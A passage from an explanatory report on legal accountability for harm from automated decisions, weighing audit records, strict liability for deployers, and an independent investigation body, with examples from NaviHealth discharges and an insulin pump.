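The guarantees depend on conditions that many companies won't meet. An exact re-run requires the same model with the same settings, and if another company hosts the model, the re-run gives only statistical evidence. All influence on the agents, whether from each other or from the people who supervise them, also has to pass through the recorded channel. At NaviHealth, the record might have shown a case manager recommending discharge on the 17th day, but not a manager's remark in a meeting about missed targets. If an organisation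 never registers a duty to check for outdated data, nobody can breach it, so the audit would clear everyone. Someone outside the organisation would need to ask whether the list of duties was adequate. Du and Chen intend their results to inform human and legal judgment, not to replace it.

### What strict liability can buy

If strict liability had covered deployers as well as manufacturers, many of the people in this report would have been better off. Walter could have recovered her savings without proving what a medical director had or hadn't read. An insurer that had to pay for every wrongful discharge, even when nobody could show it had been careless, would also have a reason to look for them.

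The strength of that reason depends on how many victims claim. Suppose a program's mistakes cost patients €1 million a year, and a proper check that costs €300,000 would prevent them all. If every patient claims, the insurer saves €700,000 by checking. But if only 18% of the losses lead to a claim, the same share as the appeals in the inspector general's figures, the insurer pays €180,000 in claims and saves €120,000 by not checking. Strict liability therefore works much better if the deployer has to tell people that a machine helped make the decision, and if someone can claim on behalf of people who are too ill to claim themselves.

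Strict liability is a poor guide to who judged well. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that a careful manufacturer has to pay for a defect it missed, while a careless one pays nothing if its work hurts nobody. That is acceptable in a system for sharing losses, but an organisation that learns only from the damages it pays will learn slowly, particularly about rare and serious harms.

Strict liability can even make explanations less likely. To prove carelessness, a victim must find out who knew what, as the prosecutors of Air France and Airbus had to. Strict liability removes that need because the victim has to prove only a defect. Under the new directive, a company can refuse to disclose its files, accept the presumption that its product was defective, and pay. The patient then has the money but still doesn't know why the pump gave an overdose, and neither do the other patients who use one.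 Countries have to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but companies will settle many cases long before a final judgment.

In American aviation, investigators explain crashes and recommend changes, while courts decide who pays. The investigators publish what they think caused a crash, but the law bars people who sue for damages from using those conclusions as evidence. A similar body for serious harm from automated decisions could examine the insulin pump even after the company had settled. It would need the power to demand records from every company in the chain, and it could investigate only a small fraction of cases. Someone like Walter, whose loss was serious but would never make the news, would still have to get an explanation from the organisation that made the decision.
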